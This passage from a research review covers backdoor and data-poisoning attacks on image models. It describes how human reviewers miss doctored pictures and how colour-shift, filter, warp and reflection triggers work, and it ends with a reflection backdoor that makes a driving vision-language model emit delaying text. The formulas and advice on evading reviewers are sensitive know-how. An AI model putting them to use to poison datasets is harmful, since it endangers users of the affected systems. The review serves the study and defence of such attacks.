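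The other option is to ask people directly. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) replaces the L1 norm with human judgement in the search for adversarial examples. This is slow, and people's answers depend on what researchers show them and ask them.

### What norms are good for

Norms remain popular for good reasons. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defends them as convenient to implement and to study mathematically. Two laboratories that test models at an L∞ budget of 8/255 apply the same limit, but they may disagree about which changes count as "natural-looking". Muthukumar and colleagues, who want to replace norms, call them a natural starting point and cite RobustBench, a public leaderboard that compares models under fixed budgets.

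Apart from stealth, a small budget also serves to keep the original label valid. According to lecture notes from MIT, the right limit depends on the application. Some norms preserve labels better than others. Goodfellow shows that under L0, L1 and L2, a handwritten digit can be closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself, which is one reason to prefer L∞.

The strongest argument for norms is that they allow proofs. Suppose that a classifier gives each class a score, and that moving a picture by an L2 distance r changes no score by more than K × r. If the winning class leads by m, it can lose at most K × r while a rival gains at most K × r. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

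r < m / (2K)

With K = 1 and a lead of 6, no change with an L2 norm below 3 can alter the answer. This guarantee includes changes that no attacker has thought of yet, so testing a list of known attacks can't provide it.

The guarantee limits some backdoors. The white pixel in the table has an L2 of 1.7, so if the proof holds for a photograph, adding that pixel cannot change the model's answer, whatever the training data contained. A poppy with an L2 of 26 is far outside the guarantee, as is a brighter exposure. The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same within the ball, not that it is correct. If mislabelled poisons have taught a model to classify a stop sign with a flower on it as a speed limit sign, the model can be proven to give that same wrong answer for every image in the ball around a photograph of such a sign.

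Most practical defences don't come with such proofs. Developers often train a model on adversarial examples within a chosen budget and then test whether it resists new ones. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model trained against L∞ attacks kept 55.7% accuracy under such attacks, but only 4.6% when the attacker slightly warped the picture. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of five kinds of change for each picture, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Training with LPIPS distance instead raised this to 32.5%. But Laidlaw and colleagues were trying to cover changes that people cannot see, and deliberately left out visible patches.

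*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". It adds that a developer can train a classifier to resist small changes to each input without detecting a backdoor in the training set. Some defences against poisoning assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples instead of the number of altered pixels, so their guarantees apply equally to a faint pattern, a pair of sunglasses and an unedited photograph.

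## How people decide that a picture looks wrong

A reviewer without the original can still compare a photograph with what they know about the world, such as where objects belong, how light falls and what colour skin is. People apply some of this knowledge quickly and well but barely use other parts of it, even when an experimenter asks them to, so an attacker can make some visibly unrealistic changes without raising suspicion.

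### Objects in their places

Psychologists call the rules about where objects belong *scene grammar*. *Processing of Scene-Grammar Inconsistencies in Children with Developmental Language Disorder* summarises the psychologist Võ's account, which compares a scene to a sentence. Large, fixed objects called anchors, such as the oven in a kitchen, predict where smaller objects such as pots will be.

Võ and Wolfe distinguish objects that don't belong in a scene from objects that belong there but are in the wrong place. According to *Attention and schema violations of real world scenes differentially modulate time perception*, an object that doesn't belong produces a negative electrical signal in the brain after about 300 to 400 milliseconds, and a misplaced one produces a positive signal after about 600.

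An experiment cited in *Semantic object processing is modulated by prior scene context* found the later signal for slightly misplaced objects but not for objects in impossible positions, such as hanging in the air. The signal therefore does not simply grow with the strangeness of the picture. These experiments also measure a reaction within the first second rather than a decision to reject a picture.

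People can find an object unexpected without seeing the whole scene. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* reports a similar but weaker signal when objects appeared on materials that didn't suit them. *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition* reports the same for textures taken from scenes, but no signal for backgrounds used to control for colour. An added object may therefore look out of place because of the surface it lies on, even in a close-up.

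### Light, shadows and reflections

People are much worse at checking light. Cavanagh (2005) gives the example of Fra Carnevale's painting *The Birth of the Virgin* (about 1467). Viewers do not find it jarring that the people in the foreground cast deep shadows while those on the plaza above cast none, or that the shadows on one wall rise.

Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2001), in *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes*, measured how poorly people notice inconsistent lighting. They showed people groups of cubes in which one cube was sometimes lit from a different direction. When all the cubes faced the same way, people could tell whether one was lit differently about 90% of the time after a 120-millisecond glance. When the cubes faced different ways, accuracy averaged 65% at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

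They then edited photographs so that the light in one part came from a direction about 90 degrees away from the light elsewhere. People saw 23 pairs of photographs and had to pick the edited one in each. With one second per picture they did no better than chance, and with five seconds they got 70% right. These people knew to look for inconsistent light. In a preliminary test, others who had to find the "doctored" picture without that hint were still at chance after five seconds. Dataset reviewers normally don't have that hint either.

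Ostrovsky and colleagues think people estimate the direction of the light separately for each part of a scene and never check whether the estimates agree. Faces seem to be an exception. People noticed inconsistent light on a face in about 300 milliseconds but took nearly twice as long when the face was upside down, which suggests that familiarity helps.

People do notice large errors. In Farid and Bravo (2010), people viewing computer-generated scenes of simple shapes spotted shadows running in opposite directions almost every time. They did only slightly better than chance when the shadows came from two lights on the same side of a room.

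In principle, anyone can check shadows with a ruler. A line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads towards the light, so in a scene with one light all such lines must meet at one point. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can judge this by eye. The researchers showed 102 people computer-generated streets, pointed out one lamppost and asked whether its shadow was consistent with the other shadows. People were right 61% of the time and accepted 54% of the wrong shadows. When other participants could turn the shadow themselves, they left it within ten degrees of the correct position only 51% of the time.

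The lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat surface also meet at one point. In three further experiments, people judged the reflection of a street sign. Their accuracy was 50% when the reflection was off by one degree on average, 62% at 2.4 degrees and 73% at 3.5 degrees. These results aren't fully comparable, because the first of these experiments also used a different viewpoint that made the meeting point harder to find.

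An attacker who adds a reflection can evidently get its position somewhat wrong without people noticing. But these experiments tested only where a reflection falls, so they do not show whether people would accept one in a picture with no glass that could cause it.

### Colour

People know roughly what colour skin, the sky and a ripe tomato should be, so a reviewer can object to a blue face more easily than to a blue shirt or a green wall.

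A colour cast over the whole picture changes the face and the shirt together, much as evening light or a badly set camera would. Ostrovsky and colleagues report that, in displays like their cubes, people quickly detected an object lit with a different colour or brightness, but were poor at detecting one lit from a different direction. If the same holds for photographs, an attacker is probably safer recolouring the whole picture slightly than recolouring a single object whose surroundings show what the light was like.

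### Bent shapes, faces and lettering

Small distortions of shape are easy to miss in a busy picture. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) gives the example of metamorphopsia, a condition that distorts vision. People who have it often notice nothing wrong in everyday life, but the distortion is obvious when they look at a grid of straight lines. A reviewer is therefore probably less likely to notice a slight warp in a picture of a hedge than in one of a tiled floor.

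People notice smaller errors in faces and lettering because they know those shapes so well. *AIGI-Holmes* (2025) lists unreadable text, unnatural faces and odd perspective among the signs of an AI-generated picture. But the list is part of the instructions for an AI model that describes images, so it is weak evidence of which signs people use.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) provides better evidence. Many AI tools for replacing part of a photograph (*inpainting*) pass the whole picture through a neural network, which slightly degrades areas the user didn't mean to change. The researchers showed 153 people 20 pictures each, one at a time and with no time limit, and asked whether each was real or AI-edited. Participants recognised 63.8% of ordinary AI edits, but only 56.2% when the researchers had restored the original pixels around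 the edit. Some participants had apparently been reacting to damage outside the edited area.

The drop depended on what was in that surrounding area. It was 15.5 percentage points for portraits in which the edit didn't change the face, 5.2 for street scenes with signs and lettering, and 0.6 for indoor scenes with neither faces nor lettering. The three collections also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faces or lettering. Still, it suggests that an attacker who bends or filters a whole picture runs the greatest risk of detection when the picture contains a face.

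### Edits made by hand

The 2017 study by Nightingale and colleagues is the largest of these tests on ordinary photographs. Each participant saw ten photographs of people in real-world scenes, half of them edited, and never saw two versions of the same one. One researcher had made the edits in five ways:

- airbrushing a person, for example by whitening the teeth;
- adding or removing an object;
- distorting the geometry, for example by shearing the top of a bridge;
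- making a shadow inconsistent;
- doing all of these at once.

Participants said whether each picture had been altered and then chose the part of a grid where they thought the alteration was. In the first experiment, they chose a location only if they had answered "yes".

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 707 | 659 |
| Correct answers overall | 66% | 62% |
| Correct on original photographs | 72% | 58% |
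| Correct on edited photographs | 60% | 65% |
| Edits located correctly | 45% (24% by chance) | 56% (17% by chance) |

People did only modestly better than guessing, even though they spent a median of 30 seconds per picture in the first experiment and 24 in the second. In 18% of the second experiment's trials with edited pictures, they correctly said the picture was altered but pointed to the wrong place. A reviewer who made this mistake might reject the picture but could not tell anyone what to look for in the rest of the dataset.

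Nightingale and colleagues expected people to find physically impossible edits, such as wrong shadows, more easily than possible ones, such as an extra boat on a river. People did so in the first experiment, but in the second they did best on single edits that added or removed something. The amount of change, measured as the average colour difference between the edited picture and its original, predicted their success better. Its correlation with the share of people who noticed the edit was 0.80 in the second experiment. In the first it was only 0.34, perhaps because file compression had added noise to the measurements.

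This may support pixel limits, especially as the participants never saw the originals. Nightingale and colleagues suggest that a larger change takes a picture further from what people expect a scene to look like. But the 30 edited pictures in the second experiment came from only six photographs, and the versions with all the edits combined a large change with several clues. The researchers also think their measure suits local edits better than changes to a whole picture, such as a filter. The measure therefore gives little guidance on colour casts.

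### Edits made by AI

More recent experiments use pictures in which an AI model has replaced part of the scene. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) varied the size of an edit independently of its plausibility. Each of the 60 photographs had four edited versions. In one photograph, the AI replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster (each 9.7% of the picture), or the bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard (each 33.8%). Fifty-nine people judged whether pictures were AI-modified while their webcams tracked their gaze.

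People looked more at larger edits, spending about 60% of their viewing time on the large ones and 16% on the small ones, though the small ones drew more attention than their area alone would predict. Plausibility had no detectable effect on how much people looked at an edit, but the odds of a correct answer were roughly twice as high for implausible edits as for plausible ones. Participants looked at the edited area in 1,381 of 1,704 trials but correctly called the picture modified in only 841, so they often looked directly at an edit and still accepted it.

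Deng found that plausibility affected people's judgements more than size did, while the second experiment by Nightingale and colleagues in 2017 suggested the opposite. This may be because "implausible" has a different meaning in each study. Nightingale and colleagues broke the laws of physics, and people are bad at spotting such errors. Deng put objects in the wrong place, such as toasters where dogs should be, and people know a lot about where objects belong. Deng's study had only 59 participants and used imprecise webcam tracking, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale, but it fits the earlier evidence on both shadows and scene grammar.

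The quality of the edit also matters. In *SAGI* (2025), 42 people told AI-inpainted photographs from authentic ones with 69% accuracy. Their accuracy was only 35% on pictures that an automatic method had picked out as deceptive, and 74% on the others. They were also poor at locating the edits. When they drew boxes around suspected edits, the overlap between the box and the real edit averaged only 15% of the area the two covered together.

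*CannyEdit* (2025) showed 137 people pairs of pictures, one real and one AI-edited, and asked which was edited. When the edits were made with the researchers' own tool, general users chose correctly 49.2% of the time and experts 42.0%, so neither group did better than chance. For rival tools, the figures ranged from 76% to 89%. The test included only successful edits, which makes the tool look better than it is but is realistic for poisoning, because an attacker can also discard failed edits.

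An attacker can also generate the whole picture. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on deliberately difficult portraits and found that they were 54% accurate. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, showed 104 people pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants recognised 63.7% of the AI-generated pictures overall but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev. Such figures go out of date as generators improve. The strongest pattern in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of gaze studies, was that detection became harder as visible flaws disappeared.

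### How natural physical attacks look

Some attackers alter the object instead of the picture, for example by painting a car with a pattern that stops driving software from recognising it. These physical attacks produce adversarial examples, not poisons, but they raise the same question of whether people find a visible change suspicious. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on these attacks. Of these, 20 stressed that their attack looked natural or stealthy, but 11 of the 20 reported no experiment to support this.

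Li and colleagues therefore built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, which contains 2,688 pictures of vehicles from a driving simulator. The vehicles were clean, had harmless painted designs or carried one of five published attacks, and the researchers varied the background, light, distance and viewing angle. They recruited 126 people on a university campus, who viewed pictures for 2.5 seconds each and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5. At least ten people rated each picture.

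Clean vehicles averaged 3.93, and the attack rated most natural averaged 2.77, which is a large gap on such a scale. Two of the attacks that scored lower had been promoted as especially natural. Even the clean pictures averaged well below 5, just as genuine photographs fell short of "definitely real" in the tests by Fazlija and colleagues.

Three attacks disguise their pattern as a familiar image, originally a bird, a cartoon character and a smiling face. Replacing these with a cat, the most natural image the researchers tried, raised the ratings by 5% to 8%. Viewing conditions mattered more, raising them by up to 35%. Attacks looked more natural from further away, in brighter light and from certain angles, while the background had no significant effect.

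These conditions did not help every attack equally. One attack looked more natural than another on average but less natural from 10 metres away. A researcher who tests attacks from a single viewpoint can therefore rank them wrongly, and an attacker who chooses the photographs can pick the viewpoint from which the attack looks most natural.

An eye tracker recorded where people looked before they gave each rating. People rated a picture as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated and when it stayed more on the vehicle. This is a correlation, and people may stare at things because they find them strange. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could try to draw the gaze elsewhere, but one of the five attacks was already designed to avoid human attention, and it produced no distinctive gaze pattern.

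The similarity measures that compare a picture with its original predicted these ratings poorly. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.46 with SSIM and only 0.11 with LPIPS, although LPIPS had closely tracked how often people noticed a difference in the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues. A network that Li and colleagues trained on PAN reached 0.75, but only 0.43 on photographs of real scenes, so it isn't a dependable substitute for human raters.

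### From oddity to suspicion

A reviewer can rate a picture "unnatural" without suspecting an attack. To suspect one, the reviewer has to see the altered part, find it odd, decide that someone edited the picture, and conclude that the person meant harm. The experiments on edited photographs cover only the first three steps, and they make those steps easier by telling people that some pictures are fake.

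A reviewer who is concentrating on another task may not notice that a picture looks wrong. Deng cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla, though many had looked right at it. Someone checking captions against photographs is in a similar position.

Reviewers who notice something odd may blame the camera, the weather or the photographer's taste, though the evidence for this is indirect. In *AI Images vs. Real Photographs*, some people took a feature as proof of a genuine photograph while others took the same feature as a sign of AI. Context also affects how people explain what they see. The 2019 paper by Nightingale and colleagues describes a study in which people judging pictures that came with news stories said they relied on the source and the caption, and rarely mentioned lighting or shadows. An accurate caption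 may therefore make an odd picture more believable.

Participants in the experiments by Nightingale, Deng, Nebioglu, Li and their colleagues could not answer "odd, but probably the camera". The results therefore can't show how often people who notice a colour cast or a stray reflection excuse it, or whether they would excuse the tenth such picture as readily as the first.

People who expect fakes are less likely to explain away oddities, but they also begin to suspect genuine pictures. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 74% of real photographs overall, but only 28% of participants recognised the least convincing one as real. In a study by Nebioglu and colleagues, participants called 28.4% of real photographs edited. Suppose a reviewer with those participants' error rates checked 10,000 pictures, 100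 of them poisoned with ordinary AI edits. The reviewer would flag about 64 poisons and 2,800 genuine photographs, so only about one flagged picture in 45 would be a poison. To keep most of the dataset, a reviewer has to let many odd pictures through.

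## Colour, style, warp and reflection as triggers

Most of the odd pictures that reviewers accept have ordinary photographic faults, such as a yellow cast, straight lines bent by a cheap lens, or a faint reflection from a shop window. An attacker can use such a fault as a trigger by applying it to the whole photograph, so that the change has no visible border that would reveal it.

A trigger that looks ordinary can also work against the attacker. If the trigger is a yellow cast, and many clean photographs with different labels already have one, the model learns to ignore it. The trigger therefore has to look normal to a person but be rare in the training data.

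### Colour shifts that fool trained models

Colour attacks started as adversarial examples. People name objects mainly by shape, a tendency that psychologists call *shape bias*, so they still call a purple frog a frog. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, used this to fool a classifier with large changes. They described each pixel by its hue (its place on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue amounts, a measure of brightness). Then they shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels together:

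new hue = (hue + δH) mod 1

new saturation = saturation + δS, kept between 0 and 1

new value = value

"Mod 1" means that a hue shifted past the end of the colour wheel starts again at the beginning. Shifting every pixel's hue by the same amount keeps the picture smooth, whereas shifting each by a different amount would leave visible speckle. Shapes stay recognisable because the brightness doesn't change.

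The attack tries random colour shifts until the classifier makes a mistake, starting with hue alone and gradually allowing larger changes in saturation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it cut a classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first random hue was enough for more than 14% of the pictures. The accuracy of a model trained to resist norm-bounded changes fell from 87.3% to 8.4%.

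Fazlija and colleagues call Hosseini and Poovendran's attack the first colour-based unrestricted attack. It shifts colours regardless of what the picture shows, so a shift that turns a red car green also turns the driver's face green. Hosseini and Poovendran considered their pictures natural-looking, but Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, called them unrealistic and easy for people to tell apart from real ones.

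Later attacks protect the colours that people know best. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, first use a neural network to divide the picture into regions such as wall, tree and person. They then work in a colour space called Lab, where L is lightness, a runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). On the n-th of up to N tries, each region changes as follows:

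(L, a, b) → (L, a + (n/N) × A, b + (n/N) × B)

A and B are random numbers, and the fraction n/N keeps the early changes small. For people, A and B are always zero. Shamsabadi and colleagues chose the limits so that plants end up between green and yellow, and sky and water between green and blue. Everything else can take any colour.

These limits rule out some natural colours, such as a red sunset, but allow unnatural ones, such as a purple road. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) criticises the lack of control over the unprotected regions and instead takes its colours from a library of colour distributions.

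Bhattad and colleagues let a second network judge which colours are open to doubt. Their attack, cAdv, uses a model that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. For each pixel, this model gives a probability p(c) to every possible colour c. The *entropy* of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty:

H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

Entropy is low for a road, which is nearly always grey, and high for an umbrella, which could be any colour. cAdv gives the model the true colours at some points in the low-entropy areas, so these areas roughly keep their colours. It then adjusts the colour hints until a classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer for the resulting picture. This worked for 99.8% of the ImageNet pictures tried against one common classifier.

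In another version, they altered the colouring model and gave it none of the image's true colours. The attack became easier, but the pictures looked absurd. In one, a grey road turned blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, a kind of fish. Pictures altered to be labelled "golf cart" turned green all over, like the grass in most photographs of golf carts. Classifiers evidently learn to associate overall colours with classes even from data nobody has tampered with.

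### A colour shift as a trigger

In *Color Backdoor* (2023), Jiang, Li and colleagues teach a model such an association on purpose. Their trigger adds the same vector to every pixel:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ + t

Here pᵢ is the colour of the i-th pixel, written as three numbers, and t is a fixed list of three numbers. Unlike the shifts in the adversarial attacks, t is the same for every picture.

Choosing t involves a compromise. A large shift looks unnatural, while a small one is hard for the model to learn. Jiang and colleagues test each candidate by briefly training a stand-in model on poisons that carry it, and then compute a score:

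score(t) = error on the poisons + penalty(t)

Lower scores are better. The error is low if the stand-in model learned the trigger easily, and the penalty is zero if the poisons stay close enough to their originals in PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. A search program tries many shifts at once and moves them towards the best ones found so far.

At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% on ImageNet. At 3%, it still succeeded 93.8% and 96.4% of the time. The search helped, but randomly chosen shifts also reached 92.0% and 87.1%, so models seem to learn colour casts easily. Poisoning lowered the ImageNet model's accuracy on clean pictures from 71.7% to 69.1%.

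PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare a poison with the original picture, so the penalty limits how much the picture has changed, not how odd it looks. Jiang and colleagues write that pictures with natural triggers need not resemble the clean ones, and that a defender without the originals would not notice the shift. If so, the penalty excludes some useful triggers, such as a strong golden cast on beach photographs. It may also permit odd-looking ones, such as a slight green tinge on faces. Because the penalty averages over all the poisons, some can look much worse than the rest.

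The labels are a bigger obstacle to getting these poisons past a reviewer. Jiang and colleagues want the pictures to look natural to someone inspecting the finished model's inputs, but in the training data they give every poison the target label, whatever it shows. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, 5,000 in each class, so a poisoning rate of 5% adds about 2,500 poisons to a single class. If that class were "airplane", a reviewer who opened its folder would find that roughly a third of the pictures were poisons, most of them showing other things, such as frogs or trucks. The attack might also work with correct labels, but its reported success rates are no evidence of that. Turner and colleagues' corner pattern became much less effective when they kept the labels correct.

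Many developers randomly vary the colours of their training pictures so that the model relies less on colour. Jiang and colleagues tried this with changes of up to 30% in hue and saturation, and the trigger still succeeded on 91.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures. They explain that a picture and its triggered version have "extremely different color styles", a difference that random variation doesn't remove. This explanation is odd in a paper that tries to keep the two versions similar, but a triggered picture can be unsuspicious without being indistinguishable from the original.

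### Filters, weather and texture

A uniform shift moves every colour in the same direction. A photo filter can treat colours differently, for instance by lightening the shadows and leaving the bright areas alone:

p′ = F(p)

F is the same function for every pixel, so two pixels of the same colour still match afterwards. *Natural Color Fool* describes an adversarial attack of this kind, ReColorAdv. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes another, Adversarial Colour Enhancement, whose function is a curve made of K straight pieces. If a colour value v, between 0 and 1, lies on the k-th piece, such a curve gives

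F(v) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + θₖ × (K × v − k + 1)

Each θ is the amount by which the curve rises over one piece. If every θ equals 1/K, then F(v) = v and the picture stays the same. Larger values at the dark end lighten the shadows, as a curve tool does in photo-editing software. The attack keeps each θ close to 1/K, so this filter's changes are also limited relative to the original.

People put filters on their own photographs, so a reviewer who notices that a picture has been filtered doesn't necessarily have reason to suspect an attack. Jiang and colleagues tested an earlier backdoor that used an Instagram filter, and it succeeded on 99.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The model's accuracy on clean pictures was 89.9%, compared with 90.1% for a model without a backdoor.

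Some triggers change the whole style of a picture, such as its weather. A generative network G learns to convert pictures from one style to another, so x′ = G(x). Its output for one pixel can depend on the rest of the picture, so in principle it can darken the sky and soften the shadows together, whereas a uniform shift would only tint them both. Jiang and colleagues list such a weather trigger among the natural ones, but don't test it because the attacker must control the training. A changed sky could also contradict a detailed caption, but not the label "car".

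Style can also come from another photograph. *Natural Color Fool* mentions an attack that makes a traffic sign look rusty, which has an obvious innocent explanation outdoors. In tAdv, Bhattad and colleagues transfer texture from a second picture. A neural network gives many kinds of response at each position in a picture, and the attack compares products of these responses:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ fᵢ(position) × fⱼ(position), summed over all positions

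The attack by Bhattad and colleagues changes a picture until its texture resembles that of a second picture and the classifier gives the chosen answer. It measures texture by which visual features occur together, regardless of where they occur. When the texture came from a random photograph, the change was clearly visible. The results looked most natural when the texture came from a photograph of the target class that the network already represented similarly to the picture under attack. The method reached about 98% success or more against three classifiers, but it produced adversarial examples rather than triggers.

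### Warps

A warp moves parts of a picture but adds no new content. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave each pixel of the new picture a small arrow (Δu, Δv) that points to the place in the original from which it takes its colour:

x′(u, v) = x(u + Δu, v + Δv)

If the arrow ends between pixels, the new colour is a weighted average of the four nearest ones. The arrows together form a *flow field*. The attack, known as stAdv, adjusts the field until the classifier gives the chosen wrong answer, and adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring arrows:

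L = Σ √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²), summed over neighbouring pixels p and q

Sliding the whole picture sideways incurs no penalty because all the arrows are equal, but tearing it incurs a large one. The attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of handwritten digits and 98.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Xiao and colleagues argue that people barely notice the bent digits because real handwriting varies in the same way.

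A short calculation shows where a warp leaves its traces. For small arrows,

x′ − x ≈ Δu × (slope of x across) + Δv × (slope of x down)

The slope is how quickly the colour changes from one pixel to the next. It is close to zero in a clear sky, where a warp changes almost nothing, and large at a sharp outline, where a tiny movement changes pixel values a lot. So a warp can produce a large pixel distance without adding anything new to the picture. A person has to know exactly where the outline should be to notice the change.

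stAdv may do less than the name "spatial transformation" suggests. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that flow attacks tend to rearrange pixels within small areas rather than bend whole shapes, however heavily they penalise roughness. The effect may be closer to local noise than to lens distortion.

These attacks compute a new flow field for each picture, but a trigger has to be the same change every time. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) applied one field to all pictures, though it still designed that field to fool an already trained model. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, drew a field at random and trained the model to respond to it. They make the field as follows:

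1. Lay a coarse grid of a few points over the picture and give each point a random arrow.
2. Scale the arrows to a chosen average strength.
3. Fill in the arrows between the grid points by smooth interpolation, which gives one arrow for every pixel.
4. Shorten any arrow that points outside the picture, since it would leave a black or plain border.

The coarse grid makes the warp smooth, because neighbouring pixels move nearly the same distance in nearly the same direction. Plain rotations and changes of perspective would have looked even more natural, but Nguyen and Tran avoided them because photographs taken from different places already differ in these ways. A poisoned image could therefore have been identical to a clean one.

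In WaNet, as in the original scenario of Gu and colleagues, the attacker trains the model and delivers it finished. The attacker can therefore mix three kinds of example during training. Clean pictures keep their labels, pictures with the chosen warp get the target label, and pictures with the chosen warp plus random disturbance keep their correct labels. The disturbed examples teach the model to react only to the exact warp. Without them, the backdoor worked just as well, but the models learned tiny pixel artefacts instead of the warp, and a standard detection method exposed them.

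The attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on each of four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the model correctly classified 94.2% of clean pictures and 93.6% of pictures with a disturbed warp. The poisons had wrong labels, but they did not have to get past a reviewer because the attacker never released them.

The warp does much worse when the attacker can only poison data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, used it without controlling the training to attack object detectors, which find and name the objects in a picture. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the warp made the detector give the attacker's chosen name to only 26.5% of the targeted objects, compared with 76.2% for a visible patch. When the aim was to make objects disappear from the results, the warp worked on 43.9% and the patch on 94.7%. Doubling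 the poisoning rate raised the warp's success rate to 58.8% for misnaming and 76.6% for disappearance. WaNet was designed for a different task from object detection, so the loss of control over training may not explain the whole drop, although the patch worked well under the same conditions.

Wang and colleagues also ran a standard implementation of WaNet on larger photographs. With dog breeds, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, but the model classified only 66.5% of clean pictures correctly, whereas most of the other attacks left this figure above 85%. With food, the attack succeeded 34.9% of the time, and the model classified 67.1% of clean pictures correctly. A developer who tested these models on clean pictures would probably have rejected them.

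Papers disagree about whether WaNet counts as data poisoning. Nguyen and Tran give the attacker total control over training, and Wang and colleagues classify the attack accordingly. Jiang and colleagues include it in their comparison of poisoning attacks and report 96.1% success on CIFAR-10, but they trained that model with WaNet's default settings, so their figure doesn't measure what an outsider could achieve by supplying pictures.

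### Reflections

When someone photographs an object through glass, the camera also records some light from the photographer's side. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, imitate this by adding a second picture to the first:

x′ = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here x_R is the picture to be reflected, and k is a *kernel*, a small table of weights. The symbol ⊗ stands for *convolution*, which replaces each pixel of x_R with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. By choosing k, their attack, Refool, can imitate three situations:

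- If the object and the reflection are equally far away as the camera sees them, both are in focus. The kernel is then a single number that makes the reflection fainter.
- If the camera focuses on the object and the reflection lies at another distance, the reflection is blurred. The kernel spreads each point over its surroundings in a bell-shaped curve.
- If the glass is thick, its front and back surfaces each reflect the scene. The kernel then produces two copies of different strengths, slightly shifted, which photographers call a ghost.

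The formula only adds light, as a real reflection does. Shapes from the second picture therefore stand out in dark areas and are hard to see in bright ones, which makes them more convincing than a pattern with the same contrast everywhere.

Refool is a clean-label attack that poisons only pictures of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The attacker starts with 5,000 everyday photographs as candidate reflections. In each round, the attacker adds 200 of them to training pictures, trains a model and counts how often each reflection makes the model assign other test pictures to the target class. The attacker keeps the most effective reflections for the next round. Liu, Ma and colleagues selected their reflections using German traffic signs, then used the same ones on faces and ImageNet photographs.

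They poisoned 20% of the target class in each dataset, or between 0.57% and 3.27% of all the training pictures. Attack success rates ranged from 75.16%, for one of two models trained on twelve ImageNet classes, to 91.7%, for Chinese traffic signs, where 0.91% of the training pictures were poisoned. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 2.1 percentage points. Under the same conditions, the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues had success rates between 46% and 79%.

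On the German signs, the blurred and double reflections each succeeded about 90% of the time, and the sharp ones 87%. A random mixture did best, at 91.7%. The double reflections changed the pictures most, with an average PSNR of 23.0 compared with 27.5 for the blurred ones. This extra change did not make them more successful than the blurred reflections, but the doubling may make a reflection more believable to someone who has photographed through thick glass.

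Refool pairs pictures with reflections at random, without checking whether each picture could have been taken through a window. This matters least for road signs, which people often photograph from inside a car. Even when each picture is believable, a reviewer might wonder why a fifth of the pictures in one class were taken through glass and hardly any in the others. Using many different reflections at least avoids repeating the same ghostly shape.

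### Reflections in driving models

Reflections are more plausible in pictures from a moving car. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned DriveLM, a set of driving scenes with questions and answers. Each scene has pictures from six cameras, and the attack added a faint reflection of a person, bicycle, car, motorbike, bus or bird to the front camera's picture.

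The attack aimed to slow the model down. Each poisoned answer began with a long irrelevant passage, either a funny story or a false notice that the model needed an update, and then gave the correct answer. A car that waits for the complete answer would react later. The attack counted as successful if the model produced the passage.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, success ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the added passage. One model, LLaMA-Adapter, showed how much the attack depends on the number of poisons:

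| Poisoning rate | Success with a bicycle | Success with a car |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 24.0% or 42.9% | 24.0% or 21.7% |
| 15% | 62.7% | 50.8% |
| 20% | 70.9% | 61.2% |

The two figures in the 10% row are for the funny story and the false notice. At the other rates, the paper gives identical results for both passages to two decimal places, so those results may not come from separate tests.

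Refool did better than the driving attack with far fewer poisons, even though it kept the correct labels. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but the driving attack altered only one of six pictures, did not search for effective reflections, and had to teach the model a long passage of text instead of a single label.

Liu, Wang and colleagues measured the length of the answers, not the time the model took, so the delay itself is uncertain. In their example, LLaMA-Adapter's answers averaged 177 words on clean pictures and 229 on pictures with a reflected motorbike, an increase of about 30%.

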